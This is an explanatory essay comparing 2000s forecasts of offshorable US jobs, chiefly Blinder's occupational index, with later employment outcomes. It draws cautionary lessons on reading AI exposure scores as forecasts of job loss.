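# How well offshoring forecasts predicted job losses, and what this teaches about AI exposure scores

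## What an exposure score measures, and what a forecast of job loss needs

Offshoring is the movement of work from one country to another. In the 2000s, economists in the United States began to rate occupations by how easily people abroad could do the work, and the press widely reported the ratings as a warning about American jobs. Economists now rate occupations in much the same way for artificial intelligence. An AI exposure score measures how much of an occupation's work AI could do or speed up, and many current estimates of the jobs at risk from AI use these scores.

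The offshoring ratings are old enough to check against later job growth. In *How Many U.S. Jobs Might Be Offshorable?*, the Princeton economist Alan Blinder (2007) estimated that between 22% and 29% of US jobs were potentially offshorable. In *Overboard on Offshore Fears*, Adam Ozimek (2019) compared Blinder's ratings with a decade of job growth in 414 occupations and found no relation between the two. Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, cited this record in its March 2026 paper on AI and the labour market as a "reason for humility" about such forecasts.

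It is less clear how far the lesson applies. Blinder wrote in his abstract that he was not estimating how many jobs would actually move offshore. The ratings may have been sound, and the mistake may have been to read them as a forecast.

### The scare of the 2000s

American manufacturers had been moving factory work abroad for decades before the offshoring of office work caused much concern. The Congressional Research Service's *Offshoring (or Offshore Outsourcing) and Job Loss Among U.S. Workers* (2012) describes how office work followed. Programmers were scarce in the late 1990s, so US firms hired companies, mainly in India, to repair software that would fail in 2000, and they reportedly liked the results. The 2001 recession then pushed employers to cut costs, just as fast, cheap data links made it easier to send work abroad, including software code, credit-card receipts and the reading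 of hospital scans. Hiring stayed weak after the recession, and some observers blamed offshoring, though one estimate put its share at perhaps 3% of net job loss in the early 2000s.

Blinder attributed the offshoring of services to better telecommunications and the entry of India and China into the world economy, and he saw both causes as lasting. He thought offshoring might grow large enough to count as a new industrial revolution. It could affect accountants, programmers and other workers, many of them with degrees, who had never thought of themselves as competing with foreign labour.

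People were already worried about offshoring in the mid-1980s, when *Automation of America's Offices, 1985-2000*, a report prepared for Congress, included a chapter on "Off-Shore Office Work".

### Offshoring, outsourcing and offshorability

A firm offshores work when it moves the work to another country, whether or not the work stays inside the firm. It outsources work when it hands the work to another company, in any country. *Alternative Measures of Offshorability* (Blinder and Krueger, 2009) gives examples. JP Morgan Chase offshores when its own office in India does security analysis that its New York office could do, while Citigroup outsources when it hires a US company to run a call centre in South Dakota. IBM does both if it moves a call centre to India and pays the Indian firm Wipro to run it.

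A job is offshorable if someone abroad could do the work without much loss of quality, even if nobody ever moves it. For example, call-centre work in Ohio is offshorable today but may still be in Ohio in twenty years.

The number of jobs that could move abroad can be far larger than the number that do. Blinder contrasted his totals, which counted jobs that could move, with a projection by the consultancy Forrester Research that about 3.4 million US service jobs would move by 2015. That is under 3% of a workforce of more than 140 million.

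AI exposure scores come in two main types. Capability-based scores use judgments of what AI could do. The best-known example, published by Tyna Eloundou and colleagues in 2023, counts a task as exposed if a tool built on a large language model (the kind of AI behind chatbots) would at least halve the time the task takes, with no loss of quality. Usage-based scores are based at least partly on records or surveys of what people use AI for. *AI Exposure Scores* (Lund, Euyang and colleagues, 2026) describes the 2023 scores as a snapshot of technical feasibility and argues that even updated versions would be "signals, not forecasts".

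### Occupations, tasks and O*NET

Neither offshoring nor AI replaces an entire occupation all at once. An occupation is a statistical category that groups jobs with similar duties, and a task is one of those duties. Most exposure scores start with tasks or activities and combine them into a score for each occupation, which requires a list of what workers in that occupation do.

The usual list is O*NET, a public database sponsored by the US Department of Labor. O*NET now has detailed data on 923 occupations and more than 19,000 task statements. It links these statements to over 2,000 detailed work activities and, at the broadest level, to 41 general ones such as "interacting with computers". The information comes mainly from a survey of workers. According to *Supporting Statement Part B* (2018), a government filing on the survey, the contractor samples workplaces and then employees within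 them.

O*NET's task statements are specific to each occupation, so they describe the work in detail but don't allow direct comparison between occupations. The general activities are the same for every occupation, and O*NET rates the importance of each from 0 to 100. In the 2006 release that Blinder used, "interacting with computers" had an importance of 75 for data entry keyers and 15 for child care workers.

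A description of tasks is a reasonable basis for judging whether someone else could do them, but it doesn't show what a supplier in Bangalore charges or how much more of a service customers would buy if it became cheaper.

### Four steps from a score to a lost job

Four things have to happen before a high score turns into fewer jobs.

1. *Feasibility.* A worker abroad, or a machine, can do the task well enough.
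2. *Adoption.* Firms actually hand the task over.
3. *Labour saving.* Those firms then need fewer domestic workers for each unit of output.
4. *Demand.* Sales of the output do not grow enough to make up the difference.

Offshorability ratings and capability-based AI scores measure feasibility. A usage-based score adds some evidence on adoption. *The Human-AI Substitution Principle* (Banerjee, Singh and Bandyopadhyay, 2026) makes nearly the same distinction, treating exposure, adoption, task reassignment and employment change as separate stages.

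Data entry is a useful example for the steps because it ranks high on lists of both offshorable and AI-exposed jobs. Keyers type information from forms and other documents into computers. Blinder gave them 100, the top of his offshorability scale, and AI covers 67% of their work according to Anthropic's usage-based score.

Even here, offshoring a particular job may not be feasible. Blinder and Krueger warned that ratings of whole occupations miss differences among jobs with the same title. A keyer who also fetches paper files for colleagues in the office has a job that nobody can do from Jamaica, whatever the occupation's score.

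Adoption is a separate matter and can be slow, as the history of data entry shows. American Airlines set up a company in Barbados in 1983–84 to process its ticket stubs. The writer Andrew Bibby reports hourly pay for data entry of $0.80 to $1.00 in Jamaica, against $7 to $8 in the United States. He also cites an estimate of just over 7,000 workers in offshore processing across the whole Caribbean. In 2002, almost twenty years after the airline's move, the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Employment and Wages, 2002* still showed 376,970 data entry keyers in the United States. The Caribbean was only one destination, so these figures do not measure how much keying had left the country. They do show that a great many of the jobs were still in the United States, despite a proven method for moving them and a wage gap of seven to one or more.

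The wage gap is only part of a firm's calculation. In Banerjee and colleagues' model for AI, the firm compares the full cost of each option and gives the task to the cheaper one. The cost of AI includes developing the system, spread over the number of times the firm uses it, plus running costs and an allowance for errors, rule breaches and damage to reputation. Even if AI can key a form well, an office may still use a clerk if it handles few forms or if a wrong digit is expensive.

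Even a firm that adopts the software may save less labour than the score suggests, because the work includes checking. O*NET's two leading tasks for keyers in 2006 were comparing data with source documents to catch errors, and sorting and verifying data before entry. If typing takes up 40% of a keyer's hours and software halves the typing time, the office needs 20% less labour per form, but the saving is smaller if someone must check the software's output. Blinder and Krueger raise a similar problem for offshoring when they ask whether any jobs have moved if the toymaker Mattel opens a factory in China to supply the US market but closes nothing at home.

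Job losses also depend on demand. An office that needs 20% less labour per form keeps all its staff if it processes 25% more forms, since 0.8 times 1.25 is 1. Cheaper data entry might bring in that extra work, for example if a library digitises an archive it would otherwise have left on paper. The price elasticity of demand measures this response, and is roughly the percentage by which sales rise when the price falls by 1%. In the simplest case, labour is the only cost and customers get the whole saving. Employment is then proportional to *a*^(1−*ε*), where *a* is the labour needed per unit and *ε* is the elasticity. If *a* falls by 20%, employment falls by about 11% with an elasticity of 0.5 and rises by about 12% with an elasticity of 1.5. Real firms have other costs and keep some of the saving as profit, so they need a stronger response from customers to keep all their staff.

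*Displacement Is Endogenous* (2026) simulates a labour market in which firms can take on human or AI workers, and the effect on unemployment depends heavily on this elasticity. The arrival of AI raises unemployment by 7.2 percentage points at an elasticity of 1.5, by 0.7 points at 4.0 and by 0.3 points at 8.0. AI ends up doing about a third of the work in every case, so even perfect adoption records could not, on their own, distinguish the large rise in unemployment from the small ones. The simulation gives a loss at 1.5, where the simple formula would give a gain. This can happen because AI workers in the simulation can also fill the new positions that growth creates. These results come from a model and are not estimates for the US economy.

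Most US multinationals that increase their offshoring also hire more people at home over the same period, according to Oldenski's *Do multinational firms export jobs?* (2019).

Data entry employment fell by about half, from 296,700 keyers in May 2005 to 147,170 in May 2021, according to the Bureau's employer survey. The Bureau expects a further fall of 25.5% between 2025 and 2035. The decline may be a success for Blinder's rating, but a headcount does not distinguish a job that went to India from one that disappeared when customers began typing their own details into a web page. The decline had also started before Blinder published. About 80,000 jobs were lost between 2002 and 2005, so a naive forecast, which simply extends an occupation's past growth, would also have predicted a fall.

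### Net employment and displacement

Net employment is the number of people in an occupation after all gains and losses. Displacement occurs when particular workers lose their jobs because their tasks are now done another way. Net employment can rise despite displacement if other employers hire faster than the affected ones lay people off.

The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Displaced Workers Summary* (2026) defines displaced workers as people aged 20 or over who lost or left a job because their workplace closed or moved, there was too little work, or their employer abolished their position or shift, whether or not technology or trade was the cause. By that definition, 7.4 million people were displaced between 2023 and 2025, and 67.6% of them had work again by January 2026. For questions about AI, it is more useful to also include people whom firms would have hired if the work had not gone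 elsewhere. In the simulation above, at the lowest elasticity, reduced hiring accounted for more of the lost human employment than layoffs did.

Wright (2013) found that US offshoring between 2001 and 2007 led to substantial job losses and substantial job gains, with a negligible net effect on workers. An occupation whose employment stayed flat over a decade may therefore have had few losses and gains, or many that offset each other. A direct count of the jobs lost would help, but the Congressional Research Service found no comprehensive data on how many Americans had lost jobs to offshoring.

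### How researchers compare scores with outcomes

Without such a count, researchers look for patterns across occupations, and three methods recur.

A *rank correlation* measures how closely two orderings agree, for instance whether the occupations with the highest scores also had the slowest growth. It suits Blinder's index because the index only ranks occupations. He gave data entry 100 and medical transcription 95, but he did not mean that transcription was 5% less offshorable.

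A *regression across occupations* fits a line through the data to estimate how much growth differs, on average, between occupations whose scores differ by a given amount. It often holds other characteristics, such as education, constant.

*Difference-in-differences* compares the change over time in an exposed group with the change in an unexposed group. If unemployment rises from 3% to 4% among exposed workers and from 4% to 4.5% among the others, the estimated effect of exposure is half a percentage point.

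All three can go wrong because of confounders, which are other differences between exposed and unexposed occupations that could explain their different outcomes. In Anthropic's data, unemployment rose much more in the pandemic among workers with little AI exposure, because more of them had to work in person. Someone who overlooked this could wrongly conclude that AI exposure protected workers from unemployment. Equitable Growth's *Estimating AI exposure is useful for research* (2026) says that most studies linking exposure to employment cannot separate the effects of AI from everything else happening in the economy, and it calls the scores themselves "conjecture" rather than measurements.

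Difference-in-differences also cannot detect a rise in unemployment that AI causes equally in both groups, because the gap between them would not change and the estimated effect would be zero.

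## How the offshorability scores of the 2000s were built

Economists scored occupations in the 2000s largely because nobody had a good count of the jobs that had already moved abroad. From 2004 the Bureau of Labor Statistics asked employers whether they had moved laid-off workers' jobs abroad, but it asked only firms with at least 50 staff that had laid off at least 50 people for a month or more. The Congressional Research Service judged that these figures understate the losses. Researchers instead identified the occupations that seemed easiest to move and counted the people in them.

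Blinder made a rough estimate in 2006 by sorting industries. He treated manufacturing as movable and health care as mostly fixed, and concluded that 42 to 56 million jobs, or 30% to 40% of US employment, could be offshored. A year later he argued that industry was often the wrong unit. A hospital can send transcription and insurance claims abroad but not nursing, and a manufacturer can move its assembly line while keeping its sales staff in the US. He therefore based his 2007 index on occupations. Ozimek later compared this index with job growth, choosing it partly because it had prompted so much discussion among economists and in the media.

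### Three questions and four categories

Blinder took 799 occupations from the government's standard list and split several large ones to get 817. He and his research assistant, Yanliang Miao, read the O*NET entry for each occupation and answered up to three yes-or-no questions about it.

1. *Must the worker be at a particular place in the United States?* If so, the occupation went into Category IV.
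2. *If not, must the worker be close to the rest of the work unit?* If not, the occupation went into Category I. A proofreader, for instance, can work almost anywhere.
3. *If the worker must be with the unit, must the whole unit be in the United States?* A yes meant Category III and a no meant Category II. An assembler has to be in the factory, but the factory can be in China.

| Category | Examples | Occupations | Workers in 2004 (millions) | Score |
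|---|---|---|---|---|
| I. Highly offshorable | Programmers, data entry keyers, actuaries | 59 | 8.2 | 76–100 |
| II. Offshorable | Most factory workers, physicists, credit analysts | 151 | 20.7 | 51–75 |
| III. Non-offshorable | Shipping clerks, radio announcers, oil field workers | 74 | 8.8 | 26–50 |
| IV. Highly non-offshorable | Doctors, taxi drivers, child care workers | 533 | 92.6 | 0–25 |

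Blinder used the first question to place 71% of American workers in Category IV, and he treated their jobs as impossible to move under any of his definitions. Category III's original label was misleading, since two of his three totals include some or all of the jobs in it. He changed the label to "hard to offshore" when he published the paper in 2009.

### Turning job descriptions into scores

Blinder next gave each occupation in Categories I to III a number between 26 and 100. He gave lower scores to work that depended more on a particular place or on face-to-face contact with customers. He relied heavily on O*NET's general activities, such as "assisting and caring for others".

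Blinder found data entry keyers and computer programmers easy to score, and gave both an offshorability score of 100. Financial analysts were harder to score, and he gave them 76, the lowest score in Category I. Their most important activities in O*NET were analysing data (96 out of 100), getting information (94) and working with computers (92), while working directly with the public rated only 28. Sales managers had O*NET ratings of 74 for working with the public and 78 for selling or influencing others, and Blinder gave them an offshorability score of 26, the lowest in Category III.

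No formula connects those ratings to the 50-point gap between the two occupations. Both have the same O*NET importance rating, 84, for maintaining relationships with other people, and computers are rated nearly as important for sales managers (85) as for analysts. Another person reading the same entries could have scored sales managers at 20, which would exclude them altogether, or at 40, which would include them in two of Blinder's three totals.

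Blinder gave a "standard manufacturing job" a score of 68, a choice he called arbitrary, and as a result 8.6 million jobs have scores between 66 and 70. The choice does not affect his totals, because every version of them includes scores of 51 and above, but it does affect how occupations rank. Packaging machine operators (68) rank just below accountants (72) and just above credit analysts (64), although nothing in the method shows that they belong there.

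Some occupations contained jobs too different to share a score. Some customer service representatives answer telephones and others travel to see clients, so Blinder assigned a quarter of them to each of the four categories, and he did the same with general office clerks. According to his appendix, about 7 million of the 37.8 million jobs in his largest total come from occupations he divided this way or similarly. Blinder and Krueger later said this involved "a lot of guesswork".

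### Where to draw the line

With the occupations in order, Blinder only had to choose a cut-off and count the jobs above it. He offered three.

- A cut-off of 51 gives 28.9 million jobs, or 22.2% of employment. Paralegals are just above it and travel agents just below, and he thought it too strict.
- A cut-off of 37 gives 33.4 million jobs, or 25.6%.
- A cut-off of 26 takes in all of Category III and gives 37.8 million jobs, or 29.0%.

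His own best guess was 26% to 29%. Data entry keyers and financial analysts count as offshorable under all three definitions, and sales managers only under the third. Stock clerks and shipping clerks make up more than half of the 4.4 million jobs that the third definition adds.

The range looks narrow because all three cut-offs apply to the same ranking. It reflects doubt about where offshorable work ends, but not about whether Blinder ranked the occupations correctly or was right to exclude 92.6 million workers at the start.

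He warned that the scale is only ordinal, so a score of 90 does not mean a 90% chance that the work will move. The totals refer to what might become possible "within a decade or two", assuming that communications improve steadily and without breakthroughs. He imagined a holographic professor lecturing to Princeton from Bangalore, but left college teaching in Category IV because he could not tell whether that would ever happen. He also kept the 2004 mix of jobs and did not predict which occupations would grow. Above all, he expected only a fraction of the offshorable jobs to leave, just as the United States still had some textile and steel workers after decades of foreign competition.

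### Checking the judgments

Blinder had hoped to calculate the scores from O*NET rather than rely on personal judgment, which other researchers cannot easily reproduce. He gave up because O*NET's categories were too broad. For example, O*NET rated "communicating with persons outside the organization" as important for both editors and telemarketers, but did not distinguish meetings from phone calls or emails.

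He built a formula anyway, as a check on his own ranking. It uses five O*NET items that suggest a need for personal contact: maintaining relationships, assisting and caring for others, working directly with the public, selling or influencing, and social perceptiveness. For each item O*NET rates both its importance to the job (*I*) and the level of it that the job requires (*L*). The formula combines them as

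*S* = Σ *I*^(2/3) × *L*^(1/3),

adding up the five items. A higher *S* means that the work is harder to move. For "assisting and caring for others", child care workers have an importance of 84 and a level of 65, so this item adds 84^(2/3) × 65^(1/3), or about 77, to their total. Data entry keyers have 4 and 9, which adds about 5.

O*NET had enough data for the formula to rank 259 of the occupations that Blinder had scored. The rank correlation between the formula's list and his own was only 0.16, where 0 means no relation and 1 means the same order. He blamed the formula, and pointed to nine occupations on which the two lists differed by at least 200 places. Telemarketers were 8th on his list and 208th on the formula's, which lowers an occupation's score for selling, even when the selling is done by telephone. Gas plant operators were 242nd on his list and 41st on the formula's, which has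 no item for work at a fixed site. His ranking is plainly better in these cases, but they are the formula's worst failures, so they are little evidence of whether he was right about the other 250 occupations.

A second person's judgment is a fairer test. Blinder hired a human resources professional with more than 12 years' experience, explained his two criteria (location and personal contact) and gave her the O*NET data but not his scores. They agreed that 202 occupations could move at least in principle, and their rankings of those occupations had a correlation of 0.38. The correlation would probably be higher for the full list, which includes easy cases such as taxi drivers, so he also compared their yes-or-no answers for all 799 occupations.

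| | Blinder: cannot move | Blinder: could move |
|---|---|---|
| **Professional: cannot move** | 385 | 83 |
| **Professional: could move** | 129 | 202 |

Blinder wrote that the two of them agreed in roughly 80% of cases and reported a kappa of 0.79. Kappa measures how much two people agree beyond chance. It equals (*p* − *e*)/(1 − *e*), where *p* is the share of cases in which they agree and *e* is the share expected by chance.

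Neither figure matches the table. They agreed on 385 + 202 = 587 occupations, which is 73%. He ruled out 64% of the occupations and she ruled out 59%, so they would agree about 52% of the time by chance. Kappa is then (0.735 − 0.525)/(1 − 0.525), or about 0.44. The table's four counts do reproduce the chi-square of 158 that he also printed, so the error seems to be in the kappa, not the table. The published version, *How Many US Jobs Might be Offshorable?* (Blinder, 2009), repeats the 0.79 and the 80%.

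A kappa of 0.44 is moderate agreement, and some of the disagreements were large. The professional ruled out 83 occupations that Blinder thought could move. Blinder's average score for them was 55.5, which is above even his strictest cut-off.

The 2009 version adds a third check, in which Harvard Business School faculty had 901 MBA students rate the occupations. The students worked in 152 teams, each assigned 20 occupations, and the average occupation received more than 20 ratings. Their ratings had a correlation of 0.60 with Blinder's ranking. One would expect a higher correlation here, because averaging many ratings cancels out individual quirks. The students estimated that 21% to 42% of jobs were offshorable, which matched the low end of Blinder's range but exceeded the high end by 13 percentage points.

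Blinder concluded that people do this task far better than computers and that the disagreement among them was tolerable. His conclusion is reasonable for judging whether the offshorable share is nearer to 5% or 25%. But the checks give less support to the ranking of individual occupations, which a comparison with later employment depends on.

### Asking workers about their own jobs

Jobs with the same title can differ a lot, so Blinder and Krueger asked about individual jobs in a telephone survey of 2,513 people in the labour force in June and July 2008. Only 17.9% of those they tried to reach took part, a rate they described as normal for such surveys. They weighted the answers to match the population and measured offshorability in three ways.

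The simplest method was to ask people whether they could do their work remotely or had to be physically present. About 19% said they could do it remotely, 68% said they had to be there, and most of the rest said they could do some of it remotely. Counting half of the in-between answers as remote gives an estimate of 25.3% of jobs that could be done remotely.

A second measure came from a series of questions about how much face-to-face contact the job involved, how much of the work the worker could do without that contact, and how much the quality would suffer. By this measure, 27.5% of jobs were offshorable.

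For the third measure, professional coders read each person's description of their job and duties and rated the job on a five-point scale from "not offshorable" to "easily offshorable". By their ratings, 20.3% of jobs were offshorable if half of the neutral cases are counted. Blinder and Krueger preferred 22% to 23%, to allow for future improvements in technology.

The three totals are close to one another and to Blinder's earlier range, and the two economists called it a robust finding that about a quarter of US jobs were offshorable. The measures differed much more on which jobs were offshorable. Each pair of measures classified 70% to 79% of people the same way, with kappas between 0.19 and 0.47.

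The methods gave similar totals but different answers for some types of jobs. The coders rated 81% of production jobs as offshorable, but only 14% of production workers said they could do their jobs remotely, and the chain of questions gave 28%. The coders rated only 16% of management, business and financial jobs as offshorable, while the answers of people in those jobs gave 46% to 54%. Blinder and Krueger sided with the coders, noting that factory workers have to be at the factory but may not have considered that the factory itself could be abroad. This is persuasive, but the coders did not judge the point independently, because their instructions listed "assembling or packaging a product" as a sign that a job was easy to offshore.

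The coders agreed fairly well. In a trial on an older survey, two of them gave the same rating to 226 of 298 jobs, or 76%. But most jobs in that survey were rated "not offshorable", so the two would have agreed on a little over half by chance. Kappa would be just under 0.5, about the same as for Blinder and the human resources professional.

In the survey of individual jobs, Blinder and Krueger found no systematic link between offshorability and either wages or the chance of a layoff. Blinder's 2007 paper, by contrast, had found that the most offshorable occupations, with 5.7 million workers, paid about 14% less than others with similar levels of education.

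### Other ways of finding movable work

The economists Jensen and Kletzer, who had begun work on the subject before Blinder's index, looked for evidence of trade in services inside the United States. They reasoned that if firms in one city already sell a service to customers across the country, firms in another country might be able to sell it too. Services that people must buy locally, such as haircuts, will be spread out in line with their customers, while services that sellers can deliver from a distance may cluster, as insurance does in Hartford. *Tradable Services* found substantial employment in service activities that clustered in this way, contrary to the usual view that services are untradable.

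Jensen and Kletzer measured clustering with a Gini coefficient, which is 0 when jobs are distributed exactly like demand and rises as they become more concentrated. If two regions each have half of a country's demand for a service, the coefficient is 0 when the jobs are split evenly, 0.1 when they are split 60 to 40, and 0.4 when they are split 90 to 10. Jensen and Kletzer classed an occupation as tradable if its coefficient was 0.1 or more. Blinder cites their early work as putting 38% of US workers in tradable occupations. Their later paper, *Measuring Tradable Services and the Task Content of Offshorable Services Jobs* (2010), gives a breakdown by occupation that puts the share at about 28%.

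They acknowledged that the method makes mistakes in both directions. It counts manicurists and acupuncturists as tradable because they cluster in big cities, and casino staff because they cluster where gambling is legal, although their work can't be sent abroad. It also counts 93% of office and administrative jobs as untradable because almost every office in the country has clerks, although data entry and billing were among the first services that firms sent abroad.

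Blinder called some of Jensen and Kletzer's results bizarre, complaining that lawyers and judges were "96% tradable", farmers and postmasters 65%, and data entry keyers only 7%. These percentages may describe whole groups of occupations. They match the shares that Jensen and Kletzer report for legal occupations (96%), office and administrative support (7%) and management (about 65.5%), the group in which the government's classification puts farmers and postmasters. His objection holds for the office group as a whole, but the method may never have rated farmers themselves at 65%.

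Jensen and Kletzer then built a second index for 457 service occupations from 11 O*NET items. Five items raise the score, including processing information and interacting with computers. Six lower it, including working with the public, thinking creatively and inspecting equipment. Mathematical technicians ranked first and barbers last. Data entry keyers ranked seventh, which corrects the main failure of the geographic method. But court reporters ranked 30th, although Blinder had ruled them out as offshorable. When Jensen and Kletzer sorted occupations into three groups by each method, 41% fell in the same group under both. Random sorting would put about 33% in the same group if the groups were equal in size.

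The Bureau of Labor Statistics already had more than 20 economists who studied occupations for its employment projections, and it used them to score offshorability. Moncarz, Wolf and Wright (2008), in *Service-providing occupations, offshoring, and the labor market*, describe how they did it. They started with 515 service occupations and removed those with insurmountable barriers, such as barbers, security guards and judges. That left 160. The economist who specialised in each occupation then gave it 1 to 4 points on each of four questions:

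- how easily its inputs and outputs can travel, electronically or otherwise;
- how little it requires contact with other types of workers;
- how little it requires local or cultural knowledge;
- how far the work is routine.

A second group of economists reviewed the points for consistency. Totals ran from 4 to 16, and data entry keyers and programmers both received 16. The 160 occupations had 30.3 million workers in 2007, more than a fifth of US employment.

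Moncarz and colleagues were as careful as Blinder about what the scores meant. They gave tax preparers a 15 but noted that tax software might reduce demand for preparers before anyone moved the work abroad. They gave physicists a 13, but many physicists depended on federal funding that they could not have received overseas.

In 2003, Ashok Bardhan and Cynthia Kroll considered only occupations in which some offshoring had already happened or was planned. They listed 49, using criteria that included a large wage gap with the destination country. These occupations held 14 million jobs, or 11% of US employment in 2001.

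The McKinsey Global Institute studied eight sectors in rich countries in 2005. It estimated that about 11% of private-sector service jobs worldwide could move to developing countries within roughly five years.

Desirée van Welsum and Graham Vickery, writing for the OECD in the same year, put the US figure at about 20%. Blinder says their method measured how intensively each industry used information technology, while Jensen and Kletzer say it relied on judgments about the tasks in each job.

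Consultancies also forecast how many jobs would actually move offshore. In 2004, Forrester raised its 2002 forecast from 3.3 million jobs to 3.4 million. Deloitte expected the world's largest financial companies to relocate up to two million jobs by 2008.

### Why the totals differed

| Estimate | What it counts | Which jobs | Period | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blinder | Jobs that could move | All US jobs | A decade or two ahead | 22–29% |
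| Blinder and Krueger | Jobs that could move | All US jobs | 2008 | About 25% |
| Jensen and Kletzer | Jobs in geographically concentrated occupations | All US jobs | 2000 | 28% or 38% |
| Moncarz and colleagues | Jobs in occupations that could move | US service occupations | 2007 | 30.3 million |
| Van Welsum and Vickery | Jobs suited to offshoring through information technology | All US jobs | 2002 | About 20% |
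| Bardhan and Kroll | Jobs in occupations with some offshoring, actual or planned | All US jobs | 2001 | 11% |
| McKinsey | Jobs that could move to developing countries | Private services worldwide | About five years ahead | 11% |
| Forrester | Jobs that will move | US service jobs | By 2015 | 3.4 million |

Much of the spread in the estimates comes from what the researchers counted. Forrester's 3.4 million and the Bureau's 30.3 million would both be correct if about one in nine of the jobs on the Bureau's list moved. Bardhan and Kroll's 11% excludes occupations that nobody had yet tried to move, so the future figure could be much higher. Blinder thought this restriction was too narrow because he believed offshoring had only just begun.

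The period an estimate covers also matters, because it affects how much future technology the estimate assumes. Work that needs better video links may be impossible to move this year but easy to move in fifteen years. AI scores raise a similar problem. *Who Counts as Exposed?* (2026) finds that it differs most from the 2023 benchmark in how much weight it gives to software that nobody has built yet, a choice that "no data can settle".

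The Bureau and Blinder agreed more than their lists suggest. About 9 million of the jobs Blinder counted as offshorable were in production, construction and mining, which the Bureau did not cover. Moncarz and colleagues removed those occupations from his list, along with the catch-all occupations they had also left out of the Bureau's. Blinder's list then had 152 occupations and the Bureau's had 160, and about three in four were the same.

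Estimates can also match by coincidence. Jensen and Kletzer suggested a cutoff in their O*NET ranking that would classify 38 million jobs as offshorable, almost the same as Blinder's largest figure. But their 38 million were all in services, while his figure included factory jobs. Similarly, McKinsey's 11% and Bardhan and Kroll's 11% are shares of different workforces.

Some of the disagreement remained when Blinder converted his 2006 estimate to McKinsey's terms. He got 31% to 47% of private service jobs, compared with McKinsey's 11%. He accepted that McKinsey looked only five years ahead and included countries where few people speak English, which makes offshoring to India harder, but he thought the gap was too large for these differences to explain. His 2007 index lowered his estimate, but most of the gap remained.

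The experts also differed on particular occupations. Moncarz and colleagues at the Bureau gave pharmacy technicians and parts salespersons the maximum score of 16. Blinder gave pharmacy technicians 32, below two of his three cut-offs, and put parts salespersons in the group that could not move. He gave general and operations managers 55, high enough to include their 1.7 million jobs in even his smallest total. Moncarz and colleagues used the same managers as an example of workers whose jobs are hard to move because they are in constant contact with the rest of the organisation.

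They also disagreed about routine work. The Bureau added points for it, and Jensen and Kletzer subtracted points for creativity, because they thought firms could more easily hand over and supervise scripted work. Blinder thought routine mattered less than personal contact, since statistical analysis and editing require judgment but can easily be done abroad. Blinder and Krueger's survey supported this view. In it, 18% of people in routine jobs said they could work remotely, compared with 32% of those in other jobs, and the coders' ratings showed essentially no difference between the two groups.

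The most important disagreement was about what a high score meant for the worker. Blinder defined an offshorable job as one that faces potential competition from places such as India and China. Jensen and Kletzer pointed out that the United States can also export services that can be offshored. They found that occupations with more college graduates tended to rank as more tradable, and they expected the United States to gain business in skilled services. In a 2008 policy brief for the Peterson Institute, they argued that most workers in tradable services were unlikely to face serious competition from low-wage countries soon. Statisticians, for example, scored 96 on Blinder's scale and ranked third of 457 on Jensen and Kletzer's. Blinder's score meant that they might lose work to people in India, but Jensen and Kletzer's ranking meant that they might gain clients there.

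## What happened to employment in the occupations rated offshorable

In 2019 Ozimek compared the scores in Blinder's appendix with job growth since 2007. He took employment figures from the American Community Survey, a large annual household survey by the Census Bureau. The survey's occupation codes differ from Blinder's and are sometimes broader, so he matched the two lists. This gave him 414 occupations with both a score and a growth rate over about ten years.

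### A decade of job growth

If offshoring had eliminated many jobs, a line fitted through the 414 occupations should slope downwards, with less growth at higher scores. Ozimek fitted the line in several ways in case the result depended on how he handled the data.

- He weighted occupations by their employment in 2007, so that bookkeeping clerks counted for far more than actuaries, and then weighted them all equally.
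- He set every score below 25 to 25, because Blinder had not ranked the jobs he thought could not move. He then tried leaving those jobs out.
- Where several of Blinder's occupations fell under one survey code, he averaged their scores. In one version he dropped the averaged occupations whose original scores differed.

None of the versions gave a statistically significant relationship, which means that chance could account for whatever slope he found.

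Ben Casselman of the New York Times reported some of the totals, which the economics blog Marginal Revolution quotes in *The white collar job apocalypse did not happen*. Ozimek had data for 26 of the occupations that Blinder called highly offshorable. Over the decade, 15 added jobs and 11 lost jobs, and the group as a whole lost fewer than 200,000. The second tier, which Blinder called offshorable, gained more than 1.5 million jobs.

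These totals are less reassuring than the regression. Blinder's top tier had 8.2 million workers and his second tier had 20.7 million. If the matched occupations held most of those workers, the top tier shrank by about 2% and the second grew by about 7%. US employment grew over the decade, so the most offshorable occupations did somewhat worse than average. This difference can easily be missed in a regression across all 414 occupations, because only 26 of them were in the top tier.

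A straight line also fits badly if moderate exposure to offshoring helps employment and heavy exposure hurts it. *Offshoring, Reshoring, and the Evolving Geography of Jobs* (Broecke, 2024), a review for the OECD, describes research that found such a pattern across industries. Offshoring reduced employment in the industries that offshored the most and in those with little exposure, while industries in between gained jobs. Ozimek's two tiers group occupations, not industries, so they don't test this pattern directly, but a loss in the top tier and a gain in the tier below would be consistent with it.

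### Similar scores, different outcomes

Data entry keyers scored 100 on Blinder's scale, and actuaries, who calculate risks for insurers and pension funds, scored 96. Casselman noted that the number of keyers had fallen while the number of actuaries had kept growing. Blinder's criteria do not explain this difference, since both jobs consist of handling information that can be sent electronically. The cause must be something he did not score, such as how much of the work employers wanted or whether software could do it.

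Official counts show when data entry jobs were lost. The figures below come from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Employment and Wages, May 2004* and the equivalent reports for May 2005, May 2007, May 2011 and May 2021.

| Date | Data entry keyers | Average change per year since the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| May 2004 | 313,590 | |
| May 2005 | 296,700 | −5.4% |
| May 2007 | 286,540 | −1.7% |
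| May 2011 | 211,200 | −7.3% |
| May 2021 | 147,170 | −3.5% |

Blinder's appendix gives 296,700 as the 2004 figure, but that is the Bureau's count for May 2005. If employment had kept falling by 5.4% a year from then, about 122,000 keyers would have been left in May 2021, roughly 25,000 fewer than there actually were. One year's change is weak evidence of a trend, but the comparison doesn't suggest that the decline sped up after Blinder gave the occupation his top score. The steepest fall in the table came between 2007 and 2011, when the recession was also cutting employment in many occupations that could not be moved offshore.

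Almost all of this decline came before the public had chatbots. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' published estimate as of mid-2024 was 154,230, slightly higher than the 2021 figure. Both are sample estimates, with standard errors of 2.4% and 1.7%, so the increase could be due to chance. From about 2023, any change in the count could also reflect AI, so later figures are a poor test of an offshorability score.

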